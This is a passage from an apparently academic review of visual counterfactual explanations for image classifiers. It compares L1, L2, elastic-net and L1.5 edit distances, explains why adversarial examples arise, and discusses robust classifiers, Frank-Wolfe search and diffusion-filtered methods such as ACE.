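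Pixel norms remain reliable for comparing weaker and stronger versions of the same edit. If halving every pixel change still leaves the image in the desired class, the halved edit is smaller by L1, L2 and the elastic net at any β. These norms ignore how the changes are arranged, but that doesn't affect the comparison because both versions have the same arrangement.

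## Why the nearest image with a new label is often adversarial

A pixel norm assigns the same distance to scattered changes as to a coherent stroke. For a search to return an edit that nobody can see, the classifier must also respond strongly when many pixels change slightly or when a few stray pixels change a lot. With a linear score, we can calculate how small such edits can be.

### The smallest edit for a linear score

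Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of d pixel values by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results, and changes its answer once the score has risen by a margin m. An edit δ raises the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rise is at most ‖w‖₂·‖δ‖₂. The L2 norm of a valid edit is therefore at least m/‖w‖₂. An edit reaches this minimum only if it changes each pixel in proportion to that pixel's weight, δᵢ = m·wᵢ/‖w‖₂², so it changes every pixel with a nonzero weight.

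For L1, the rise is at most the largest absolute weight times ‖δ‖₁, so ‖δ‖₁ must be at least m divided by that weight. Changing only the most influential pixel achieves this minimum. If that pixel reaches black or white before the rise reaches m, the remaining change goes to the next most influential pixel.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a 28 by 28 pixel scan and a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, with every weight equal to 0.01 and m = 2.

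| | Scan, 784 values | Photograph, 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the weights | 0.28 | 3.88 |
| Smallest L2 norm of an edit | 7.14 | 0.52 |
| Change per value in that edit | 0.26 | 0.0013 |
| The same in grey levels out of 255 | 65 | 0.34 |
| Smallest L1 norm of an edit | 200 | 200 |

The smallest L2 edit is clearly visible in the scan. In the photograph, it changes each value by a third of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Raising 51,000 of the photograph's values by one full level would have the same effect on the score and still be invisible. The smallest L1 norm is the same for both images. Since no value can change by more than 1, at least 200 values must change in each image, which is a quarter of the scan but only 0.13% of the photograph.

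If each value in the photograph moved up or down by 0.0013 at random, the effects on the score would mostly cancel, and it would typically move by about 0.005 instead of 2. A classifier can therefore be robust to camera noise and still change its answer after an equally faint edit whose changes all push the score in the same direction.

The example assumes that the weights stay at 0.01 as the number of values grows. If the photograph were an enlarged scan, each weight would shrink in proportion, and the change would remain at 65 grey levels. If the L2 norm of the weights stayed at 0.28, the change would fall to 4.7 levels. High resolution makes invisible edits possible only if the classifier's total sensitivity grows with it, or at least does not shrink too fast.

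Over a small enough edit, a neural network's scores change almost linearly, with the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepFool, an attack that relies on this. DeepFool takes the smallest L2 step that would change the label under the linear approximation, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats until the network's label changes.

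### Which pixels the L1 term keeps

The elastic net gives a solution between these two extremes. To find the smallest elastic-net edit that just reaches the margin, let μ be the value placed on each unit of score gained (a Lagrange multiplier). As a pixel moves, the distance grows at the rate β + 2|δᵢ| given earlier, while the gain is μ|wᵢ|. The pixel therefore stays where it is if μ|wᵢ| is at most β. Otherwise it moves in the direction that raises the score until the two rates are equal, at

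|δᵢ| = (μ|wᵢ| − β)/2

μ takes the value at which the pixel changes together raise the score by exactly m, whereas the prediction weight c is chosen in advance.

Suppose 20 pixels of a scan have a weight of 0.5, the other 764 have a weight of 0.05, and m is again 2.

| L1 weight | Change in each of the 20 | Change in each of the 764 | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 13.95 | 0.76 |
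| β = 0.001 | 0.146 | 0.0141 | 13.73 | 0.76 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.89 |

At β = 0.1, μ equals 1. The 20 sensitive pixels each move by (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2, sharing the change equally because of the grouping effect described earlier. The other pixels stay unchanged because 0.05 is below β. They drop out of the edit once β reaches about 0.044.

The L1 term thus restricts the edit to the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. These pixels may lie along the stroke that would turn a 5 into a 6, or they may be scattered over the empty margin. The formula depends only on the weights, so the size of the edit doesn't depend on where the pixels are. A sparse edit looks meaningful only if the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive form a recognizable feature, such as that stroke.

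### Grey levels in a real network

Chen and colleagues measured such edits on Inception-v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Each photograph has 268,203 values, from 299 by 299 pixels in three colours. For each of 100 photographs, they searched for edits that would change the network's label to each of nine wrong classes, and the searches in the table always succeeded. The table shows the average norms of these edits, converted to grey levels. The two elastic-net searches differ only in how they choose among the valid images.

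| Search | Mean absolute change | Root-mean-square change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 0.22 | 0.35 | 8 |
| Elastic net, smallest elastic-net distance | 0.07 | 0.77 | 61 |
| Elastic net, smallest L1 norm | 0.04 | 0.79 | 75 |

Dividing the L2 norm (0.705 for the first search) by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square figure. The mean comes from the L1 norm and is smaller because it gives less weight to the few large changes. Since the mean is 0.22 levels, more than half the values must change by less than half a level. Rounding the image to 256 levels would return those values to their originals.

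The elastic-net edits are less than a third as large as the pure L2 edits by L1, but more than twice as large by L2. Together, the two norms show how concentrated the change is. The pure L2 edits have the same norms as an edit that changes 108,000 values by about half a grey level each. For the elastic net with the first rule, the equivalent is changing about 2,000 values, less than 1% of the photograph, by 9 levels each. These equivalents are rough because they use averages over many images.

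Chen and colleagues describe the altered images from CIFAR10 and ImageNet as "visually indistinguishable". They support this claim with printed examples rather than a test on viewers. The arithmetic makes the claim very plausible for the L2 edits. It is less certain for the elastic-net edits, because a jump of 61 levels in a single colour value might show up as a speck on a plain sky, although it would probably disappear among feathers or grass.

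They also found ImageNet the easiest of their three collections to attack, judged by the change per pixel, and MNIST the hardest. For the pure L2 search, the root-mean-square change was 18 grey levels on MNIST, 1.8 on CIFAR10 and 0.35 on ImageNet. This order matches the linear example, but the classifiers and pictures also differ. The L2 norm less than doubled from CIFAR10 to ImageNet, although the number of values per image grew 87-fold. With fixed weights, the norm would have shrunk by a factor of about 9, and if the pictures had only been enlarged, it would have grown by the same factor.

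### Why the nearest image is usually a mistake

A small edit that changes the label a classifier gives a photograph hardly ever changes the photograph's real class. Freiesleben (2020) explains why in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and those of different classes lie far apart. The classifier must still assign one of its few classes to every input, including kinds absent from its training data. An image close to the original but with a new label therefore probably comes from a region where the classifier is unreliable.

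The search makes this worse because it picks the closest image with a new label, so it returns a genuine change of class only if no misclassified image is closer. Sharif and colleagues slightly shifted and rotated images of a dog and a horse. Both stayed recognisable, but the changes had L2 norms at least forty times that of the average attack on the same dataset. Turning a horse into a convincing dog would change at least the outline, so an L2 search would almost certainly find a misclassified image first.

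Why trained networks make so many mistakes so close to real images is still disputed. Freiesleben summarises four accounts:

- Szegedy and colleagues place adversarial examples in regions of low probability that training and test images miss.
- Goodfellow and colleagues blame the nearly linear behaviour of networks.
- Tanay and Griffin reply that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and blame tilted class boundaries that run close to the data.
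- Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks use patterns that predict the class well but that people do not use.

The linear calculation shows how small an edit can be for given weights, but not why training produces such weights, so it can't be used to choose between these accounts. The last account matters most for explanations because it implies that an edit that looks like noise may reveal a pattern that really helps the classifier.

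### One calculation with two names

Researchers disagree about whether such an image fails as an explanation or shows something true about the model, but they agree that the same optimisation problem produces both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

Pawelczyk and colleagues try to make the connection exact for a linear score. They compare a version of Wachter's search that uses a squared L2 penalty with DeepFool and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They conclude that, with suitable settings, all three return (m/‖w‖₂²)·w, the smallest L2 edit derived above.

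The claimed equivalence holds only in the limit as λ, the weight on the distance, approaches zero. The paper's formula for Wachter's search simplifies to m·w/(‖w‖₂² + λ), so for every positive λ this edit stops short of the margin and differs from the other two. The paper instead gives λ = ‖w‖₂²/(‖w‖₂² − 1), which is negative for the 784-value example above and so would reward distance. The equivalence also concerns squared L2, whereas Wachter and colleagues recommended a scaled L1 norm, which would change a single value in the linear case. The experiments used tables of data from areas such as lending and criminal justice, so they do not show how closely the methods agree on images.

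Even an exact equivalence would not settle the dispute, because the same procedure can produce a good explanation for one input and a useless one for another.

### Sparse edits and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial images make poor explanations. The first was that the standard attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread small changes over many variables instead of altering a few. The elastic-net results suggest that this reason is incomplete, because those edits are concentrated on few values and still change the label from ostrich to vacuum. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) makes the same objection with a more extreme case, an attack by Su and colleagues that changes one pixel. In most cases, some single-pixel change could produce at least one wrong class. Although the altered pixel is visible, pointing it out explains nothing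 about the picture.

Their second reason was that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", which they considered at least as important as closeness. They added that researchers could not rely on counterfactuals as explanations for natural images until they could better describe which images are realistic. Browne and Swift grant that the special noise in an adversarial image is unlikely to arise by chance. But they find it odd to call the image impossible, since people have printed such images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the network.

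The printed images show that an adversarial input can exist, but Wachter and colleagues were concerned with whether it belongs among realistic images, and a deliberately manipulated print may not. Zaher and colleagues raise a stronger objection, citing studies that found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, some of them made with generative models. If those studies are right, keeping the search among realistic images removes only some meaningless edits. The evidence depends on how well a generative model represents the manifold, which is hard to check for photographs.

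### Inputs that mean something

Browne and Swift attribute the difference to the meaning of the inputs. A change of income explains a loan decision because people know what income is and can judge whether it should matter. The redness of one pixel has no such meaning, and the features that people would cite are spread across many pixels. In their view, image classifiers will become explainable only if researchers can find human concepts in a network's hidden layers. An explanation could then be that an image would have been labeled "car" if a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active.

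This explains the one-pixel edits well but goes too far in two respects. First, an edit to meaningful inputs can still be deceptive. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets a loan by listing two more pets than she owns, which is an easy edit to understand. Second, pixel edits can be meaningful. In the hand-edited digits from the experiment by Sharif and colleagues, each changed pixel meant nothing by itself, but together they formed or removed a stroke. Meaningful edits therefore exist in pixel space, but a norm does not steer a search toward them.

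### Whether the new label is wrong

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a classifier that is always correct. It would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because a search could find the nearest 9 to a given 3. On this view, the barely altered ostrich that the network labels a vacuum is adversarial, and it is also a counterfactual if no valid image lies closer.

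The argument works as a definition, but a correct label does not guarantee a good explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a handwritten 6 as a 0, and an invisible edit changes the label to 6. The new label is correct, so the edited scan is not adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, but a reader learns no more from it than from the ostrich. His definition also requires the image to have a true label. An image edited into noise has none, so it is not adversarial either, but it is no more useful as an explanation.

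A perfect classifier would remove the invisible edits, but the smallest edit would still tend to produce an ambiguous digit. The nearest 9 to a 3 would lie at the border where the true label changes, so it would be about the least convincing 9 possible.

Freiesleben calls it an empirical question whether a better distance would produce fewer adversarial examples. Zaher and colleagues say that it can, if the distance comes from networks trained to withstand small edits. This contradicts Browne and Swift, who hold that changing the distance does not change the nature of the method.

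### How recent papers draw the line

Recent work on image counterfactuals mostly treats invisible edits as failures and adds a requirement that excludes them. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) require a counterfactual to be plausible as well as valid and close to the original. This rules out adversarial images, which they accept are often valid and close but consider implausible.

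Whether a plausibility requirement excludes adversarial images depends on what "plausible" means. If it means that people find the picture realistic, the altered ostrich passes, because it looks like an ordinary photograph of an ostrich. If it means that the image lies on the data manifold, the on-manifold examples cited by Zaher and colleagues also pass. Requiring the image to look like its new class would exclude the altered ostrich, which looks nothing like a vacuum. Van Looveren and Klaise tried to impose this stricter condition with prototypes.

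Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe their method as essentially an adversarial attack carried out on the data manifold, so for them a counterfactual differs from an ordinary adversarial attack in where the search takes place. They also argue that sparsity penalties make it impossible to find simple global changes, such as a change in lighting. This is too strong for the elastic net. If every pixel has the same weight, the formula above changes all of them equally at any β, which slightly brightens the image. But if some pixels have much larger weights than the rest, a large enough β confines the edit to those pixels, and the change in lighting is lost.

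By contrast, the paper on medical counterfactuals discussed earlier presents these edits as useful for auditing. This position fits Freiesleben's distinction between explaining a model and explaining the process the model is supposed to represent. "With these pixel values, the network would have answered vacuum" is a true statement about the network. An engineer can learn from it that the answer is fragile and in which direction. It is misleading if read as a statement about ostriches and vacuums, or as a list of the features the network normally uses to tell them apart.

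Allowing larger edits would avoid many of these images, but those edits could include unnecessary changes. Freiesleben describes an explanation of a loan decision that changes the applicant's gender along with the facts that mattered, although the model does not use gender. The applicant would wrongly conclude that gender had affected the decision. A larger and more convincing image edit carries the same risk. If an edit turns a 3 into a realistic 9, some of the new ink may be there only because nines usually have it, and the picture alone does not show which strokes were needed to change the label.

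## Using pixel norms with robust classifiers

One way to avoid invisible edits is to keep measuring distance in pixel space but use a robust classifier, which is trained to keep its answer under all edits below a given norm. Researchers who tried this found that the choice between L1 and L2 still affected the images, and some chose an Lp norm with p between 1 and 2.

### What adversarial training changes

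Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier robust. For each training image, a short gradient search looks for the edit, within a set norm limit, that most increases the classifier's error. The training step then adjusts the network to give the edited image the correct label. The network thus learns to keep its error low on the worst edits within that limit, not only on the original images.

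The linear score from the previous section shows why this affects the gradients. An edit with an L2 norm of ε can lower that score by up to ε·‖w‖₂, so large weights make the classifier easier to fool. Adversarial training therefore tends to keep a weight only if it separates the classes by more than the worst edit can remove. Outlines and large patches of colour often separate them by that much, unlike most faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, similarly finds that deep classifiers have a strong tendency to ignore features that don't help to tell classes apart, and that adversarial training exploits this.

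*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives a related reason, based on earlier work by Srinivas and Fleuret. The gradients of an ordinary classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, so nothing in ordinary training makes them meaningful. Adversarial training removes much of this freedom because its loss depends on an attack that follows the gradients.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with visible features such as edges, and that adversarial examples for these networks often look like members of the other class. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) calls gradients "perceptually aligned" if following them towards a class adds features people associate with that class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General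 Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of an image, so the effect is not specific to adversarial training. They left its cause open.

### Searching within a fixed budget

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, replaced the penalty on distance with a limit:

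maximise the probability of class t at x0 + δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and every pixel between 0 and 1

The limit ε is a *budget*. Unlike the prediction weight c, it directly limits the size of the edit, and no search over c is needed. But the resulting edit is generally not minimal, because the search keeps raising the probability after the label has changed and so tends to use the whole budget. Finding a minimal edit this way would require repeating the search with smaller budgets until the label only just changes.

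Augustin and colleagues took test images that all their classifiers had mislabelled and used 500 gradient steps to edit them toward the correct class. On CIFAR10, with L2 budgets from 0.5 to 3, the robust classifiers produced pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. Class features already appeared at a budget of 1. With a plain classifier, the same search reached very high confidence immediately, but the edits contained only fine-grained noise. Replacing the penalty with a budget therefore does not help unless the classifier is robust.

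They also developed RATIO, a training method that applies adversarial training to unrelated images as well and trains the network to assign them low confidence. With RATIO, the network typically assigned high confidence to a class only once the image showed features of that class. The evidence for the quality of the counterfactuals consists of pictures, but these include 48 randomly selected CIFAR10 examples, which reduces the risk of cherry-picking.

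On larger photographs, new features often looked slightly transparent, as if painted over the old object. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed L2 budget. Their explanation is consistent with L2's tendency, described earlier, to favor small changes to many pixels.

### L1 specks and L2 backgrounds on ImageNet

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) studied the choice of norm on ImageNet in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. They took a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that others had adversarially trained against L2 edits, and trained it for three more passes through the data against L1 and L∞ edits as well.

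L2 edits changed the whole picture. When the search turned a cougar into a cheetah, it also altered background areas unrelated to either animal. L1 edits changed too few pixels, and in a picture of a dung beetle, isolated pixels took on extreme, unnatural colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose the exponent 1.5 as a compromise, and the resulting edits were mostly on the object.

The budgets they used help explain these faults. The table shows two extreme ways of using each budget on a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

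| Budget | Values it can move from 0 to 1 | Equal change to every value, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of 400 | 400 | 0.7 |
| L1.5 norm of 50 | 353 | 4.5 |
| L2 norm of 12 | 144 | 7.9 |

The L1 budget allows strong changes to a few hundred values, but only a tiny change to each value if the search spreads it over the whole image. The L2 budget allows fewer strong changes, but it does allow a visible haze across the image. The L1.5 budget allows nearly as many strong changes as L1, and also allows moderate changes over a larger area.

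The budgets depend on resolution. For CIFAR10, Boreiko and colleagues used an L1.5 budget of 6. Enlarging an edit of that size from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies its norm by about 13, to 80, so the ImageNet budget of 50 allows only weaker changes than the CIFAR10 budget does. This may be one reason they could turn a deer into a bird on CIFAR10 but often could not reach very different classes on ImageNet.

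### The Frank-Wolfe search

A common way to stay within a budget is to take a gradient step and then move to the nearest allowed image. For L1.5, no efficient method exists for finding that nearest image. Boreiko and colleagues instead adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the allowed region. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the target class's log-probability for every pixel of the current image.
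2. Find the allowed image s that would score highest if the log-probability were linear. Its difference from the original has the direction of gᵢ at each pixel and the size min(rᵢ, k·|gᵢ|^(1/(p−1))). Here p is the exponent of the norm, rᵢ is the distance from the original value to black or white in that direction, and k is set so that the edit uses the whole budget. If the budget exceeds what the pixel limits allow, every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves all the way.
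3. Move part of the way to s. The new image is (1 − γ) times the current image plus γ times s, where γ is between 0 and 1. Any point between two allowed images is also allowed, so no correction is needed.
4. Shorten the next move. In iteration k, now counting iterations, γ is M/(2 + √k). M starts at 2 and shrinks by a quarter whenever progress stalls.
5. After 75 iterations, repeat from another random starting point. Of five such runs, keep the image with the highest probability for the target class.

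The exponent p determines how step 2 distributes the change across pixels. At p = 2, each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient. At p = 1.5, it changes in proportion to the square of its gradient, so a pixel with a tenth of another's gradient changes a hundredth as much. As p approaches 1, nearly all the change goes to the pixels with the largest gradients. Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks ignored the limits on pixel values during this step and clipped the image afterwards. Including the limits in the step gave slightly but consistently better results.

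### Dividing a change between three pixels

The L1.5 ball and the elastic net both lie between L1 and L2, but they spread a change across pixels differently. Suppose a linear score has weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on three black pixels, and the label changes once the score rises by 0.21. The table shows the smallest edit that changes the label under each measure.

| Measure | Pixel with weight 0.4 | Pixel with weight 0.2 | Pixel with weight 0.1 |
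|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.525 | 0 | 0 |
| L1.5 | 0.460 | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| Elastic net, β = 0.4 | 0.460 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Elastic net, β = 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.183 | 0.067 |
| L2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

The L1.5 edit and the elastic-net edit at β = 0.4 change the two stronger pixels by almost the same amount, but the elastic net leaves the weakest pixel unchanged. L1.5 changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient, so its edits are sparse only in the sense that most of the change falls on a few pixels. A count of changed pixels would not show this kind of sparsity.

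The proportions of the elastic-net edit also change with the strength of the edit, while a true norm like L1.5 gives the same pattern at every strength until pixels reach black or white. If the score has to rise by only 0.105, every L1.5 change halves, and the middle pixel still accounts for 19% of the total. The elastic-net edit at β = 0.4 becomes 0.25, 0.025 and 0, and the middle pixel's share drops from 22% to 9%.

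Using a budget instead of a penalty does not affect how a linear score's change is divided. An L1.5 budget of 0.50 gives the same row of the table as asking for the smallest L1.5 edit that raises the score by 0.21. A budget lets the user fix the edit's size in advance, though the search may fail to reach the class, whereas with a penalty the size depends on c, β and the image. The shape of the distance and the way of enforcing it are separate choices, so one could also use an elastic-net budget or an L1.5 penalty.

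### Image quality, viewers and object masks

Boreiko and colleagues compared the three norms in several ways. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a recognition network's responses to generated images with its responses to real ones; lower is better. Because an unedited photograph would score well, they also edited images unlike the classifier's training photographs, which score badly if left unchanged. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged edits of 94 images. Boreiko and colleagues also measured how closely the edits overlapped the object, using 2,048 images with outlined objects. They took the pixels that carried 95% of the change and divided the area these shared with the object by the total area covered by either.

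| Measure | L1, budget 400 | L1.5, budget 50 | L2, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, ordinary photographs | 9.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| FID, unusual images | 35.7 | 22.6 | 23.1 |
| Judged realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Judged to show meaningful class features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Judged subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |
| Overlap with the object | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

L1 was clearly the worst. L1.5 was only slightly better than L2, except in subtlety, where its advantage was larger. Boreiko and colleagues report significant differences in realism (p = 0.02) and subtlety (p = 0.00005) but not in meaningful features. These tests probably overstate the certainty because they seem to treat the answers as independent, although only 18 people gave them. Even with L1.5, viewers considered most of the edited images unrealistic.

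The comparison with L2 is reasonably fair on size, since the L1.5 edits had an average L2 norm of 11.0, close to the L2 budget of 12. But the order of the FID scores depends on the classifier. Before the extra training against L1 and L∞ edits, the two FID scores averaged 16.4 for L1.5 and 15.6 for L2, so L2 did slightly better. For the main CIFAR10 classifier, two of the paper's tables give different averages for L1.5 (26.3 and 28.8) but the same average for L2 (26.7).

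The type of robustness mattered more than the choice between L1.5 and L2. With a plain ResNet-50, L1.5 edits had an average FID of 29.8 and raised the classifier's confidence without adding any features of the new class. With a ResNet-50 trained only against L∞ edits, the average FID was 23.8, and one further pass of training against several norms reduced it to 15.1.

Some failures remained with the robust classifier. Turning a black-and-white soccer ball into a yellow tennis ball requires large colour changes over a large area, which even an L1.5 budget of 100 did not allow. In another picture, the search painted a ghostly crutch over a flagpole. Erasing an old shape still adds to the pixel distance, even when the classifier is robust.

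### Which exponent between 1 and 2?

Boreiko and colleagues compared an exponent of 1.5 only with 1 and 2. Duhme and colleagues tested the range in steps of 0.05 on five convolutional networks (three ResNets and two VGGs) and four transformers (two ViTs and two Swins). For each exponent, they set the budget so that the attack reduced the network's accuracy to a third of its normal value.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, and the Hoyer measure, a rescaled ratio of L1 to L2. Both are zero if every pixel changes equally and close or equal to one if only one pixel changes. To measure smoothness, they compared each edit with a blurred copy, a copy stripped of fine detail, and a prediction of each pixel from its neighbours. A smooth edit differs little from any of these.

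For each network and dataset, they rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the exponent whose lowest score among the five was highest. For convolutional networks, the best exponent was about 1.3, with or without adversarial training. For transformers, it was usually 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more. For one Swin network, it rose from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training.

Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at the expected p = 1, partly because the study used a different algorithm at exactly p = 1. For most networks, the Frank-Wolfe search at p = 1.01 changed fewer pixels than the L1 algorithm did, so sparsity depends on the algorithm as well as the norm. The study's printed formula for the Frank-Wolfe step omits the power 1/(p − 1), so it is correct only at p = 2 unless that power is restored.

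As defined in the paper, the smoothness measures also do not correct for the strength of the edit. Halving every pixel change halves the difference from the blurred copy, so a fainter edit counts as smoother. Edits with the same effect on the classifier tend to have a smaller L2 norm when p is closer to 2, which could explain some of the apparent gain in smoothness.

These results apply only partly to explanations. They support the idea that an exponent between 1 and 2 can avoid both isolated specks and a haze over the whole image. But the attacks aimed to lower accuracy, and the study did not test whether the edits showed features of a new class, so a smooth, compact smudge would score well without explaining anything. The exponent of 1.3 for convolutional networks also differs from the 1.5 that Boreiko and colleagues used on a ResNet-50, so neither is a safe default for a new classifier.

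### Which classifier does the edit explain?

The main objection to this approach is that it explains a robust classifier, while most classifiers in use are plain ones. Searching the plain classifier directly doesn't solve this, and *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) calls such attacks impractical for this purpose. One reply is to put the robust classifier into use, so that the model being explained is also the working model. However, robust classifiers are less accurate on unedited images, as shown here in percent for plain classifiers and for classifiers trained against smaller and larger L2 edits.

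| Images | Plain | Trained against smaller edits | Trained against larger edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 10 classes | 96.2 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet, grouped into 9 classes | 96.6 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR100, 100 classes | 81.5 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0 | – | 57.9 |

The last row comes from Boreiko and colleagues, and the other rows come from the 2020 paper on RATIO. Losing two points of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for readable explanations, but losing 18 usually is not. The gap to the best plain classifiers is even wider. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists two with accuracies above 87% on ImageNet.

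Weaker adversarial training sacrifices less accuracy. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training against very small edits already gives gradients with visible class features, at an accuracy comparable to that of plain models. But on CIFAR10, Boreiko and colleagues found that training against L2 edits of 0.1 was too weak to give good counterfactuals, while 0.25 was enough. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates counterfactuals while the network learns and reuses some of the partly changed images as adversarial examples, which improved both the network's robustness and the plausibility of its explanations.

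Another reply is that a robust classifier can reveal faults that plain classifiers share. When Boreiko and colleagues searched for edits towards "granny smith", an apple variety, text-like marks kept appearing. They checked the training photographs and found watermarks in 90 of 1,300, including 53 from the same picture agency. They then added that agency's watermark to test images and measured precision, the share of images labelled "granny smith" that really showed one. Precision fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust classifier and from 90.3% to 53.2% for a plain ResNet-50. For a much more accurate plain network, it fell from 90.3% to 68.3%.

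This is good evidence that the method can find faults in the training data. It does not show that an edit explains a plain classifier's decision about a particular photograph, since the robust and plain classifiers may rely on different features there. The researchers confirmed that the watermark result carried over to the plain networks by testing it on them directly, and any other finding would need the same check.

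In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) instead use the robust classifier to guide a plain one, along with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. At each step they compute both classifiers' gradients. If the angle between the two is larger than a set limit, they turn the robust gradient towards the plain one until the angle equals the limit. A small enough step in the resulting direction raises the plain classifier's score for the target class. Väth and colleagues found that, with a limit of 30°, such edits reached the target class on average 95% and 90% of the time for the two accurate plain networks.

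The edits are therefore mostly valid for the plain classifier, but the guide affects how they look. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angles between the two gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 images and found that 97.73% were above 60°. When the gradients are nearly perpendicular, the 30° rule gives a direction with about 0.87 parts plain gradient and 0.5 parts robust gradient. In the 2022 paper's example, the plain gradient alone produced hardly any visible change, so most of what a viewer sees probably comes from the robust part. The 2023 paper concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the plain classifier alone.

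## Measuring or restricting the edit in another space

A search can avoid many invisible edits without changing a plain classifier if it no longer relies on raw pixels alone. It can take its steps in one space and measure the size of the edit in another. REVISE, an older method that Zaher and colleagues use for comparison, takes its steps in the latent space of a generative model but measures the edit in pixels. Other methods use no distance and rely on a generative model to keep the picture realistic.

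### A diffusion filter in front of the classifier

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie keep both the steps and the distance in pixel space but change what the classifier sees. Their method, ACE, minimises

classification loss of F(x0 + δ) + λ·d(x0 + δ, x0)

where F is a filter built from a diffusion model. The distance d is either L1, with λ = 0.001, or L2, with λ = 0.1. ACE never adds the two together, so its penalty is not an elastic net. The procedure for one image is as follows:

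1. Add a little noise to the current image. For small face photographs, ACE goes 5 steps into a noising process of 50.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise again. The result is the filtered image.
3. Compute the classifier's loss on the filtered image, and trace its gradient back through the denoising steps to the unfiltered image.
4. Move every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Repeat steps 1 to 4 fifty times.
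5. Build a mask. Add up each pixel's changes over the three colours, divide by the largest such sum in the image, spread each value over a square 15 pixels wide, and keep the area above a threshold, usually 0.15.
6. Add noise to the edited image and remove it once more. At each denoising step, replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original.

The denoising has to remove an adversarial edit, because the noise alone would not. In the earlier linear example, a photograph with 150,528 values, changing each value by a third of a grey level raised the score by 2. Random noise with a standard deviation of 25 grey levels would typically move the same score by only 0.4, because most of its effects cancel. The diffusion model rebuilds the picture from what remains recognisable under the noise, so a pattern far fainter than the noise mostly disappears. *Diffusion Counterfactuals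 for Image Regressors* (2025) likewise describes the aim as filtering out artefacts while keeping the structure of the image intact. More noise would remove more artefacts but also more of the original, so Jeanneret and colleagues chose an amount that left the picture looking similar and its class unchanged.

Step 4 uses only the sign of the gradient, so the distance term can change the direction in which a pixel moves but not how far. Because no soft-thresholding follows, a pixel that hardly affects the class tends to step away from its original value and back, and only the mask guarantees unchanged pixels.

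The mask depends on the largest change in the image. Suppose the search changes the mouth by 0.6 and the hair by 0.08. The ratio of the hair's change to the mouth's is 0.13, below the threshold, so the original hair returns. If the mouth changes by only 0.4, the ratio is 0.2 and the new hair stays. Away from the border, the smallest possible mask covers 15 × 15 = 225 pixels, or 1.4% of a 128 by 128 image.

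### L1 or L2 behind the filter

Jeanneret and colleagues compare the two norms but report no experiment without the distance term, so its contribution is unknown. On ImageNet, they edited photographs from three pairs of classes, moving each photograph towards the other class in its pair. The similarity scores below compare a separate network's codes for the original and edited images, and 1 means identical.

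| Pair of classes | Valid with L1 | Valid with L2 | Similarity with L1 | Similarity with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% | 81% | 0.915 | 0.904 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% | 0.909 | 0.879 |
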